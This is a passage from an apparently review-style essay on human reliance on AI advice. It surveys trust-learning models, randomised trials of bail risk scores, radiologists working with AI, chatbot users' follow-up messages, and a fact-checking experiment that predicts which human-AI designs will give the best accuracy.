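
surprise = result − perceived chance that the AI was right

new b = b + (learning rate for b × surprise)

new w = w + (learning rate for w × surprise × log-odds of the stated confidence)

Each learning rate has one value for when the AI was right and another for when it was wrong. With the two starting values, this makes six numbers per person.

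The researchers fitted the model to data from 200 online participants, who each completed 50 trials. In each trial, participants watched moving dots for one second, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's confidence was informative. The AI was right half the time. The researchers randomly assigned its confidence to be standard, too high, too low, or reversed, meaning higher when the AI was wrong.

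The following example uses the average learning rates for the overconfident AI, which are 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w after a wrong answer, and 0.29 for b and 0.55 for w after a right one. The person starts with b and w both at 0.6, close to the fitted averages.

On the first trial the AI is 60% confident, which is log-odds of 0.41. The person's log-odds are 0.6 + (0.6 × 0.41) = 0.84, or a 70% chance that the AI is right. It turns out to be wrong, so the surprise is −0.70. Baseline trust falls by 0.46 × 0.70 = 0.32, to 0.28. Sensitivity falls by 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.41 = 0.01, to 0.59. Three more trials go as follows:

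| Trial | AI's stated confidence | Perceived chance that it is right | Result | b afterwards | w afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | Wrong | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 90% | 83% | Right | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 60% | 66% | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 60% | 58% | Wrong | −0.24 | 0.77 |

After four trials, the person thinks an answer given with 60% confidence is 52% likely to be right, down from 70%. Their estimate for an answer given with 90% confidence has fallen much less, from 87% to 81%. The person has begun to treat the two differently but still greatly overestimates the 60% answers, since this AI is almost never right at that confidence.

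Real participants' accuracy rose between the first ten trials and the last ten, from 62% to 86% with standard confidence, from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI, and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one. The average fitted values for the overconfident AI imply that, by the end, people judged it right when its stated confidence exceeded about 66%, close to the best possible cutoff of 73%. Reversed confidence was harder, and accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%. In that group, 44% of participants were right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

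The model's predictions matched 75% of participants' choices. Li and Steyvers compare this only with the 50% expected by chance, and report no competing models or held-out predictions. Chance is a weak baseline here, because in the last ten trials a fixed rule that always applied the best cutoff would have matched at least 83% of choices in every group except the one with reversed confidence. The two figures are not directly comparable, since late choices are easier to predict than early ones, but the model needs a stronger test.

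Two of the paper's interpretations also go further than the evidence. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed faster after wrong answers than after right ones, which the researchers describe as a rapid loss of trust after confident mistakes. But the AI's typical stated confidence when wrong was 50%, and only about one wrong answer in 70 came with more than 75%. The researchers also attribute some people's failure to learn the reversed scale to their low learning rates for w. But they had sorted people by later accuracy, and with the reversed scale nobody could become accurate without changing w, so the low rates are mostly another way of saying that these people did not learn.

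### Asking people what they believe

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking participants for the hidden quantity directly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people do ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. The same simulated AI was right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials. Participants chose whether to answer themselves or delegate to the AI, saw the right answer, and then stated how likely they thought the AI was to be right next time.

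The researchers compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule recommends:

ideal change = (result − ideal estimate so far) ÷ (n + number of results seen)

Here n is the strength of the person's starting belief, expressed as a number of imagined earlier results. The researchers calculated it from what people said they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. If someone starts at 60% with an n of 9 and then sees the AI make an error, their belief should drop by 0.6 ÷ 10, or 6 percentage points.

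Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have (0.52, where 1 is ideal). Some of the shortfall may come from measurement, because if people's answers to the hypothetical questions gave a poor estimate of n, the result could fall below 1 even for people who updated perfectly.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks, much as reliance did in the crop-watering experiment by Erlei and colleagues. People who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher. An optimistic temperament could produce some of this pattern. But when the researchers left reported beliefs out of the equation, the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted people's starting beliefs, which temperament can't explain because the order of the tasks was random.

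Trust in the AI and self-confidence, the two factors in the older comparison, both predicted delegation. The odds of delegating were about 1.2 times as high when belief in the AI was 10 points higher, and about 0.86 times as high when self-confidence was 10 points higher. The two estimates (1.92 and −1.54 in log-odds) are fairly close in size given their standard errors of 0.32 and 0.34, although the paper's abstract calls beliefs the main driver. Neither belief nor self-confidence was randomly assigned, so a deferential temperament could again affect both the ratings and the choices.

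### Rival mechanisms and new interfaces

Stated beliefs would also help resolve an ambiguity in *Learning to Trust*. In its model, someone who thinks the AI is 70% likely to be right says "right" 70% of the time. Another person might hold weaker beliefs but choose the likelier answer more consistently. If their b and w were half as large, but their consistency doubled the log-odds behind each choice, they would say "right" with the same probability on that trial. The average w rose from around 0.6 to 2.8 in the three groups without reversed confidence. People may have come to see the AI's confidence as more informative, or they may have started choosing the likelier answer more consistently.

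Parameter recovery would show whether the model can separate its own terms, such as the four learning rates. It would not reveal the problem described above, because the simulated people would all follow the model's own rule. None of the papers on the four main models (Tejeda and colleagues; Li and colleagues, 2023 and 2024; Li and Steyvers) reports a recovery test in its main text.

Other researchers are already revising the earliest of the four. Marques Mourato and Boidot (2026), in *Probabilistic modeling of JAS behavior*, reanalysed the picture-sorting data and concluded that the table of switching probabilities needs refinement to explain unexpected results. They tested their own approach on the same data and on decisions by sonar analysts, who looked for mines with advice from two humans and an AI. They report that simple models can predict people's choices.

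A model that predicts well under one interface may still fail under another. Participants in *Learning to Trust* had no useful evidence of their own, so its model has no term for the evidence people would have in a real task. Its learning rule also requires a result after every decision, as does the hidden Markov model, which Li and colleagues say may not work where people get no immediate feedback. *Decoding AI's Nudge* covers three kinds of interface but fits separate parameters for each, so its estimate of how someone responds to immediate advice does not predict how they would respond to highlighted facts.

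Li and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that general-purpose methods may predict choices but do not explain how advice affects them. Li and Steyvers say that separating baseline trust from sensitivity to the AI's confidence helps identify whether a user trusts the AI too much in general or misreads its confidence scores, which would call for different remedies. Their experiment gives this some support, because randomly assigning people to different AIs moved both measures in the expected directions. Baseline trust fell to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose to 2.5 with the underconfident one, while sensitivity became negative only when confidence was reversed. These changes show that people learned different rules from different AIs, but they may not have done so by adjusting two separate quantities.

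A model's hidden quantity does not have to be real if the model is used only to predict whether a user will accept the next piece of advice. The predictions just have to be accurate, and the interface has to stay the same. Tejeda and colleagues came closest to testing a model across interfaces, since they observed switching directly in a second group that saw the advice later. But they compared that switching with the strategies inferred from the first group only in general terms. A stricter test would have used those strategies to predict how often the second group would switch, and then measured the error.

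## Evidence from courts, clinics and recorded chatbot conversations

Judges, doctors and chatbot users make decisions that matter to them, so their behaviour should be a better guide to real reliance than behaviour in tasks that researchers invent. But records of real decisions are hard to interpret causally. The advice and the decision share causes. For example, a long criminal record raises a defendant's risk score, and would make a judge stricter even without the score. The records also have selective labels, because courts see how defendants behave after release only for those they release. And the records don't show what the judge would have decided without the advice.

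Researchers have three main remedies:

- **Random provision of advice.** The decision-maker sees the advice in a randomly chosen half of cases, so a difference in decisions between the halves is an effect of the advice.
- **Random assignment of cases to decision-makers.** Some courts allocate cases to judges more or less by chance, so strict and lenient judges handle similar defendants. The lenient judges' cases reveal outcomes that the strict judges' decisions hide.
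- **Thresholds.** Some systems make a recommendation only when a score falls below a cut-off. Cases just above and just below it are nearly identical apart from the recommendation, although the comparison applies only to cases near the cut-off.

### A randomised trial of risk scores

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge chooses between a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which requires a deposit first. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risks that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the recommendation for every case but gave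 it to the judge only when the case number was even.

The first year of the trial covered 1,891 defendants. The judge gave signature bonds to 74.8% of them without the score and 74.4% with it, and Imai and colleagues concluded that the score had little overall effect on decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the same decisions with what the score recommended:

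| Recommendation | Given cash bail when the judge did not see the score | Given cash bail when the judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |

The score made the judge stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others, and the two changes cancelled out in the average.

The trial also shows how far agreement overstates reliance. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the score and 69.9% without it, so seeing the score raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). If the score never pushed the judge away from its recommendation, the judge switched in about 19% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed (95% interval roughly 6% to 32%).

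A second trial of the same score, in four Utah counties, found a similar change in how often judges agreed with its recommendations. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,855 cases that judges decided from written files, without a hearing. The Utah judges were much harsher than the score, unlike the judge in Dane County, who was more lenient than it. When the score recommended release without cash bail, the Utah judges agreed in about 20% of cases if they had not seen the recommendation and 28% if they had. Across all cases, agreement was about 42% without the recommendation and 48% with it.

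### Counting errors that nobody can see

It is harder to tell whether the score improved the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then offends, or cash bail to someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. Courts have no record of how many people given cash bail would not have offended on a signature bond.

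Random provision makes it possible to estimate the change in these hidden errors. Chance decided which cases came with a score, so the share of defendants who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same with and without it. Each additional one whom the judge releases is therefore one fewer whom the judge gives cash bail unnecessarily:

change in unnecessary cash bail = −(change in signature bonds for people who do not offend)

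When the judge did not have the score, 22.4 of every 100 defendants received a signature bond and were later arrested for a new crime, and 52.4 received one and were not. With the score, the figures were 21.3 and 53.1. The published counts therefore imply nearly 2 fewer errors per 100 defendants with the score, but the 95% interval runs from about 9 fewer to 6 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between defendants and also found no significant change for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

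The judge did better than the score would have done alone. The score recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, whereas the judge imposed it on 25% when the score was hidden. The score alone did not decide any defendant's case, so the researchers calculated the highest and lowest error rates that the data allowed. Across that range, following the score would have meant more unnecessary cash bail. The judge had information that the score lacked, including a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes a lawyer's account of the defendant's job and family.

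The final results, in Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, confirm that the score changed decisions modestly. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, the share given signature bonds fell from 58% to 45% when the commissioner (the judicial officer deciding the case) could see the score. This fits Green and Chen's online finding that a score made people more sensitive to risk, but the trial can't show whether the score changed how risky commissioners thought defendants were or how much weight they gave to risk.

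Defendants' behaviour did not change. The share who committed a new offence before their case ended was 28% with the score and 27% without, and the researchers found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Danser and colleagues are not certain why, but they think it likely that the score distinguished poorly between high-risk and low-risk defendants and that bail itself rarely affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

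If that estimate is right, even a large change in decisions would hardly affect crime. Moving 13 more defendants in every 100 to cash bail would prevent less than one offence, assuming they were no easier to deter than anyone else. The estimate also undermines the definition of a correct decision, which counts cash bail as correct for someone who would offend either way, even though it prevents nothing. *Triage Score* therefore proposes judging each decision by what would happen under every option, including the costs of bail.

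### Judges who override an algorithm

Comparing judges can show whether they are right to depart from an algorithm. Suppose a court randomly assigns similar defendants to a strict judge and a lenient one. The strict judge releases 70 in every 100, of whom 10 offend, and the lenient judge releases 90, of whom 16 offend. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, the additional 20 include 6 offenders, a rate of 30%. We couldn't learn this rate from the strict judge's records, because the strict judge doesn't release those 20 people. The calculation also assumes that judges affect offending only by deciding whom to release.

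In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used differences between judges to study bail decisions in a US city. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose no better than at random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness.

This can be true even though the judge in Dane County made fewer errors than the score would have, because the two studies concern different places and ask different questions. An algorithm can rank defendants by risk better than most judges do and still recommend detaining too many of them. In Dane County, much of the score's disadvantage came from its harsh recommendations. Angelova and her co-authors examined the cases in which judges departed from the algorithm, so their result doesn't show how well the same judges would have decided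 without it.

### Recommendations and blame

Judges in Kentucky already received risk scores for defendants. In June 2011, they also began receiving explicit recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off. This made it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

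Since the judges had risk scores before the change, new information about the defendant is an unlikely explanation. Albright suggests instead that a recommendation protects the judge:

recommendation → less blame if the decision turns out badly → decision

This mechanism is missing from the four main explanations of reliance. The result is consistent with it but doesn't prove it, because judges might instead have treated the recommendation as court policy. Most laboratory studies could not detect this effect because nobody blames their participants for wrong answers.

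Blame might also explain how judges behave before elections. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed. Judges who became stricter because voters were watching would also have agreed with more recommendations to detain, so they may not have relied more on the algorithm.

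### Radiologists reading real cases

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past cases. For each case, they randomly varied whether the radiologist saw an AI's probability for each condition and whether the radiologist saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use.

To avoid selective labels, the researchers had five experienced chest specialists assess every case and treated their average opinion as the right answer. This standard doesn't depend on what the radiologist in the experiment decided, though it isn't the same as a confirmed diagnosis. Radiologists also read the same cases with and without AI. One group of 33 read 60 cases under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Another 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it.

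The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced the average error by 4%.

The AI's average effect on radiologists' performance was close to zero because it helped in some cases and did harm in others. Radiologists did better when the AI's prediction was confidently negative and worse when the prediction was uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who were uncertain on their own, but it worsened the performance of those who had been confident, and usually right, that there was nothing to find.

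To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave each source:

final log-odds = (0.88 × log-odds from own reading) + (0.26 × log of the AI's evidence)

The ideal weights would both be 1 once the AI's evidence had been corrected for overlap with the radiologist's own. The radiologists therefore gave the AI much too little weight. But underweighting alone can't explain why the AI made some decisions worse, because a person who moves in the right direction but not far enough should still do at least as well as before.

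In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists made a second mistake by treating the AI's reading as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients and the AI puts one patient's chance at 30%. Taken alone, this is evidence for the condition. But if the radiologist has noticed a shadow and puts the chance at 50%, the AI's lower estimate from the same image is a reason to be less sure, and the right combined answer might be 40%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence becomes more sure instead, moving to 79% if the estimate gets full weight and 59% if it gets a weight of 0.26.

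In this example, underweighting the AI limits the damage from double-counting. A designer who noticed only the underweighting and persuaded the radiologist to trust the AI more would make the diagnosis worse.

Part of the evidence for double-counting is a model comparison that the researchers had not preregistered, but the data also support a more direct prediction. In cases where double-counting should push radiologists in the wrong direction, the AI increased their average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In cases where they should still move in the right direction without going too far, the AI reduced their error by 0.095. Underweighting alone would have reduced the error in both groups of cases.

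The weight of 0.88 does not rule out overconfidence, which a fact-checking experiment identifies as the main cause of underuse. The calculation starts from the probabilities that radiologists gave without the AI, which would already include any overconfidence. However, the researchers found similar results after correcting each radiologist's probabilities to match how often the condition was present.

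The AI's effect also varied among radiologists, and 48% of them improved with it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of their data by Yu and colleagues, in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. They also cite a 2026 study by Martin, which found larger gains among people who judged their own accuracy well. They conclude that, for the average radiologist, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it. If radiologists learned to combine the AI's advice with their own judgment correctly, many more cases would be worth giving to a radiologist working with the AI.

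### What chatbot users say next

Recorded chatbot conversations offer far more data but much less control. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two public collections of about 98,000 conversations. One contains conversations that people chose to share from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and the other contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to have them collected.

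A language model sorted the users' replies. "Checking" meant asking for evidence, reasons or confirmation, such as "What is your source?" "Challenging" meant disputing the answer or proposing a correction, and "accepting" meant carrying on without doing either. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels, but nobody measured how many checking or challenging replies the model had missed. Of the 368,644 replies to answers that could be checked, 28.7% were labeled checking or challenging.

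These labels describe what users say next, not what they believe or do. Someone who silently looks up the answer and finds it correct counts as accepting, and so does someone who privately rejects it and changes the subject. Users who leave after an answer don't appear in the data. The researchers didn't assess whether the answers were right, so the data can't show overreliance or underreliance.

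Several features of an answer went with more questioning:

| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 times as likely | 1.04 times |
| Suggests verifying the answer | 1.23 times | 1.24 times |
| Refuses a request | 1.83 times | 2.09 times |

The researchers adjusted for the topic, the AI model, the length of the answer and its place in the conversation. They could not adjust for the difficulty of the question or the user's scepticism. A hard question may make the chatbot hedge and the user ask for a source, even if the hedging itself has no effect.

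Some associations also changed with the setting. In conversations about technical help, users checked uncertain answers more but challenged them less. When the chatbot showed its reasoning, users tended to challenge answers more in the shared conversations and to check them more in the other collection. A designer who treated one of these results as the effect of showing reasoning could reach the opposite conclusion from a designer who relied on the other result.

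Users who had just checked or challenged an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one. Some of this could be because one bad answer makes people warier, as the trust explanation predicts, but most of the association came from differences between conversations. Some conversations contain more questioning throughout, perhaps because of the user or the subject. Comparing replies within the same conversation reduced the association to between −3 and +8 points, depending on the method and the length of the conversations.

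About 32% of the answers were flagged as appealing to research, experts or another authority. Some were flagged wrongly, and a small audit suggests that the share correctly flagged is nearer 21%. Only 1.3% of the answers contained a web address, though the records may omit sources that users saw on the screen. Even so, many users apparently had to search for evidence themselves. According to the effort explanation, this would discourage them from checking.

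### Comparing field and laboratory results

In both laboratory and field studies, checking varied greatly between people or conversations. When Yazan and colleagues tracked web browsing, many participants checked every answer and many others checked none. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer chatbot conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. The radiology results support Amin and colleagues' theory that a person who neglects overlapping evidence can do worse with an AI's help.

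The findings differ most clearly on whether people rely too much or too little on AI advice. In many laboratory experiments people accept a large share of wrong advice, whereas the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and the Dane County judge seldom switched. Expertise may explain some of the difference. Online workers choosing ingredients were right less than half the time alone and had little basis for questioning the AI's suggestion, while judges and radiologists had training and additional information. The national security professionals studied by Logg and colleagues also gave little weight to advice.

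Professionals also made mistakes that some lay people avoided, so expertise doesn't explain everything. The online participants who sorted pictures for Tejeda and colleagues made good use of the AI's confidence, while the radiologists did worse when the AI was unsure. The online participants saw the right answer after every picture. The radiologists had read about the AI's accuracy and looked at 50 examples of its output beforehand. Feedback may therefore matter more than professional training for learning when to rely on an AI.

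Higher stakes don't reliably improve how people use advice. Paying people more for right answers reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, but offering radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. They may already have been trying as hard as they do at work, since they were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the cases. In the courts, higher stakes may encourage judges to avoid blame, which doesn't necessarily mean avoiding errors.

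Some of the disagreement could also come from the choice of cases. Laboratory researchers often include many wrong answers to measure overreliance. Field studies select cases too. Angelova and colleagues studied overrides, Albright studied marginal defendants, and Biswas and Lin studied users who kept talking.

A hospital could reduce these problems by hiding its AI's output for a random sample of scans and asking specialists to review a random sample of all scans, whatever the first radiologist decided. It could also randomly give some radiologists regular feedback on their decisions. Such a trial would measure how the AI and the feedback each affect decisions on ordinary cases, made by doctors who are responsible for the patients.

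## A fact-checking experiment that predicted the effects of new designs

A trial in a hospital or court measures the effect of a design that someone has already built. A designer with several ideas would rather know beforehand which one is worth building. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tried a way to find out. They measured how accurately people checked facts under one design, used the results to predict accuracy under other designs, and tested those predictions in a second experiment. Two of the three researchers also worked on the radiology experiment.

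### One curve in place of a model of the mind

The method applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. An AI gives each statement a calibrated probability of being true. The designer can let the AI decide a case (automation) or pass the case to a person with all, some or none of the AI's information.

The designer needs only one fact about people, which is a curve:

V(x) = the chance that a person answers correctly when the AI's message implies a probability x that the statement is true

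If V(0.5) is 0.62, people get 62% of answers right on statements that the AI gives a 50% chance of being true. The curve already includes the effects of trust, effort and overconfidence, so the designer does not have to separate them. Economists call V a sufficient statistic because, once the designer knows it, no further detail about people's behaviour would change the choice of design.

This works only if the AI's message affects a person's accuracy through x alone. The wording of the message must not matter, so any phrase that conveys 70% has the same effect as the number. The mix of cases behind the number must not matter either. If people see "70%" beside every statement in a set, they must be equally accurate whether the AI rated all the statements at 70% or half at 50% and half at 90%.

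The assumption holds for someone who combines the AI's evidence with their own, provided the two sources are independent once we know whether the statement is true. It holds even if the person combines them incorrectly. Someone who gives their own evidence double weight, as in the earlier log-odds example, still responds only to x. The assumption can also hold if people work less when the AI is more certain, because their effort then also depends on x.

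It fails when the person and the AI draw on the same evidence. In the extreme case, the person has exactly the same information as the AI. When the AI rates a statement at 50%, the person is just as unsure and has an even chance of being right. Now suppose half the statements in a set are true, and the AI rates every true one at 100% and every false one at 0%, but the designer hides these ratings and shows "50%" each time. The person is certain about every statement and gets them all right, so accuracy is 100% instead of 50% even though the message is the same.

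### When to automate and how much to disclose

On a statement with probability x, the AI alone is right with a probability equal to the larger of x and 1 − x. The designer should therefore automate whenever

V(x) < the larger of x and 1 − x

If the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true and people get only 85% of such statements right, the AI should decide. A person who made the best use of the advice would be at least as accurate as the AI, because they could always copy its answer.

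For the remaining cases, the designer has to choose how much of the AI's information to show. Suppose the AI rates some statements at 24% and an equal number at 81%, and the designer shows the average, 52.5%, for all of them. In the fact-checking experiment, the curve was at 73% for the first group and 79% for the second, so people who saw the separate figures would get 76% right on average. At 52.5% the curve was only at about 63%, so merging the groups would lower accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

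If V is convex, meaning it never bulges upward, merging messages can never raise accuracy, so the designer should show the AI's exact probability. This still holds with automation, because the AI's own accuracy is also a convex curve, and taking the higher of two convex curves at each point gives another convex curve. If V did bulge upward somewhere, perhaps because people stopped checking once the AI seemed fairly sure, hiding some information could help.

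### Stage 1: measuring the curve

In July 2024 the researchers recruited 1,501 US adults online. Each judged 30 statements, for a total of 45,030 judgements. The statements came from a database of claims based on Wikipedia, and 65.4% of them were true. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and it had no internet access. The researchers calibrated its probabilities against the database's answers.

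Participants saw the AI's probability, could search the web, and gave their own probability with a slider. An answer above 50% counted as "true". They then learned the right answer. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning $20.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone at 73.3%. But the curve showed that they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, they got 62% right. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying it. A statistical test found no evidence against the curve being convex (p = 0.96).

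The best design was therefore to automate statements below 33% and above 69%, and to show people the AI's probability for the rest. The researchers chose four other designs to compare with it:

- **Automate without showing:** the AI decides statements below 40% and above 67%. People decide the rest, knowing only that 57% of them are true.
- **Show everything:** people decide every statement and see the AI's exact probability, as in Stage 1.
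- **No AI:** people decide every statement, knowing only that 65% are true.
- **Stoplight:** people decide every statement but see only one of three figures, 24%, 57% or 81%, which are the averages for statements that the AI rates low, middling and high.

A short calculation shows how one curve can predict several designs. The published figures imply that about 13% of statements fall in the stoplight's low group, 33% in the middle and 54% in the high group. The curve is at 73%, 64% and 79% for the three messages, so predicted accuracy is

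(0.13 × 73) + (0.33 × 64) + (0.54 × 79) = 73.3%

The design that automates without showing divides the statements at the same points. The AI decides the low group, where it is right 76% of the time, and the high group, where it is right 81% of the time:

(0.13 × 76) + (0.33 × 64) + (0.54 × 81) = 74.7%

The paper's own predictions, from unrounded figures, are 73.2% and 74.8%.

### Stage 2: testing the predictions

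The researchers committed to the designs before testing them. An August 2024 amendment to their registered plan, in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024), listed all five designs and their cut-offs. Stage 2 ran in September. The amendment also explained that they had added the stoplight partly to give the theory a harder test. It did not list the predicted accuracies, but these follow from the Stage 1 curve and the cut-offs.

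The 2,000 participants in Stage 2 were all new. Each judged eight statements under every design, in random order.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate and show | 75.1% | 74.9% | 0.342 |
| Automate without showing | 74.8% | 74.7% | 0.734 |
| Show everything | 73.5% | 72.3% | 0.014 |
| No AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 0.022 |
| Stoplight | 73.2% | 72.5% | 0.175 |

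None of the predictions missed by more than 1.6 percentage points. The researchers had also drawn five conclusions from the curve about which designs would do better, and Stage 2 supported all five. The differences below are in percentage points, calculated before rounding:

| Comparison | Predicted difference | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|
| Automate and show, against show everything | +1.7 | +2.6 |
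| Automate and show, against the AI deciding everything | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| Automate and show, against automate without showing | +0.3 | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Show everything, against no AI | +6.2 | +3.5 |
| Show everything, against stoplight | +0.3 | −0.2 (not significant) |

The third row shows that once the AI had decided the cases it was sure about, showing people its probability for the rest made almost no difference. A probability close to 50% gives a person very little information. The AI and the people both contributed to accuracy, but by handling different cases.

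### How good were the predictions?

The predictions for the two automated designs were easier to get right than they look. Nobody in Stage 2 judged the automated statements, so the researchers calculated accuracy on them from the AI's calibrated probabilities and used the same figure in both the prediction and the result. Errors could come only from the statements left to people, which were less than half of the total in both designs. Even so, the implied errors on those statements are less than one percentage point.

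Two of the five conclusions were that a difference would be very small. The experiment could reliably detect differences of about 1.4 points, so it confirms that these differences are small but can't confirm a figure of 0.3.

The curve's clearest failure was overestimating how much AI assistance helps when people decide everything. It predicted a gain of 6.2 points in accuracy, but the actual gain was 3.5. The five predictions also failed a joint test. If all of them had been exactly right, chance would have produced misses at least this large only about 1% of the time (p = 0.010).

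Part of the failure came from a difference between the two stages, not from the assumption behind the curve. The show-everything design was identical in both, but accuracy fell from 73.5% in Stage 1 to 72.3% in Stage 2. Participants in Stage 2 judged more statements, worked slightly faster and saw several versions of the AI, any of which might explain the drop. When the researchers measured the curve again using the show-everything judgements from Stage 2, its predictions for the other four designs passed the joint test (p = 0.170). This is a less demanding form of out-of-sample prediction, because it predicts how the same people respond to new designs.

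The new curve still predicted too large a benefit from AI assistance, at 5.5 points, because people without the AI did better than expected. The researchers had predicted their performance from the height of the curve at 65%, which was measured on statements that the AI was unsure about. But people without the AI judged all kinds of statements, including those that the AI would have been sure about, which were easier for people too. This contradicted the assumption that the mix of cases behind the number didn't matter.

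The violation was small in this experiment. Accuracy without the AI should have been 73.5% if people and the AI had shared all their evidence, and 67.3% if their evidence had been independent. It was 68.9%, much closer to the second figure. In radiology, where the doctor and the AI read the same image, the same method could overstate the benefit of AI assistance by much more.

The curve predicted accuracy better than a standard alternative called algorithmic triage, which chooses who should handle each case. Triage assumes that a person's accuracy on a case stays the same whatever the design. Using data from people without AI help, it would have predicted 61% accuracy on the stoplight's low group and 74% on its high group. The curve predicted 73% and 79%, and the observed accuracies were 73% and 78%. The comparison shows how far off a designer's predictions can be if they ignore how people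 react to the AI's message. It isn't a severe test of the curve, because triage makes no allowance for that reaction.

### Overconfidence or neglect of the AI?

The curve shows that people should have followed the AI more often when it was sure, but it doesn't show why they didn't. They might have given the AI's evidence too little weight or their own too much. These two errors can't be distinguished from yes-or-no answers alone. Agarwal and colleagues tried to separate them in an analysis they had not preregistered.

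They began with people who worked without the AI. Suppose the statements that these people rate at 90% are true only 75% of the time. Their evidence then really supports 75%, whatever they say. The researchers used this correction to estimate how strong people's own evidence was. They then examined the answers of people who saw the AI's probability, and estimated how far each source had moved them. With independent sources, both weights should be 1:

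final log-odds = (1.6 × log-odds from own evidence) + (0.8 × log-odds from the AI)

People gave the AI nearly the right weight and their own evidence far too much. Stage 1 participants' raw answers also show overconfidence. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false.

The researchers then used a more flexible version of this equation to calculate how much accuracy would improve if people stopped making each error. Removing overconfidence would add 1.7 percentage points, removing neglect of the AI would add only 0.1, and perfect reasoning would add 2.2. Removing overconfidence probably helps more because it brings the two weights closer to balance. In the simpler equation, reducing the weight on people's own evidence to 1 would leave weights of 1 and 0.8, whereas raising the AI's weight to 1 would leave 1.6 and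 1.

This conclusion assumes that the slider answers reflect people's real beliefs. Suppose people gave their own evidence a weight of 1 and the AI's a weight of 0.5, but moved the slider 1.6 times as far from the middle, in log-odds, as their beliefs justified. The estimated weights would again be 1.6 and 0.8, but their mistake would be underweighting the AI's evidence. The $20 lottery rewarded people for giving honest probabilities, which makes this less likely. The analysis also assumes that everyone combines evidence by the same rule.

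The radiologists showed the opposite pattern, giving roughly the right weight to their own reading and far too little to the AI's evidence. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. The two studies can't establish this, because they also differed in the task, how much evidence people shared with the AI, and how the researchers estimated the weights.

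If overconfidence is the problem, fact-checkers need feedback on their own judgments more than proof of the AI's accuracy. But showing them the right answers may not be enough, since these participants saw the right answer after every statement and were still overconfident.

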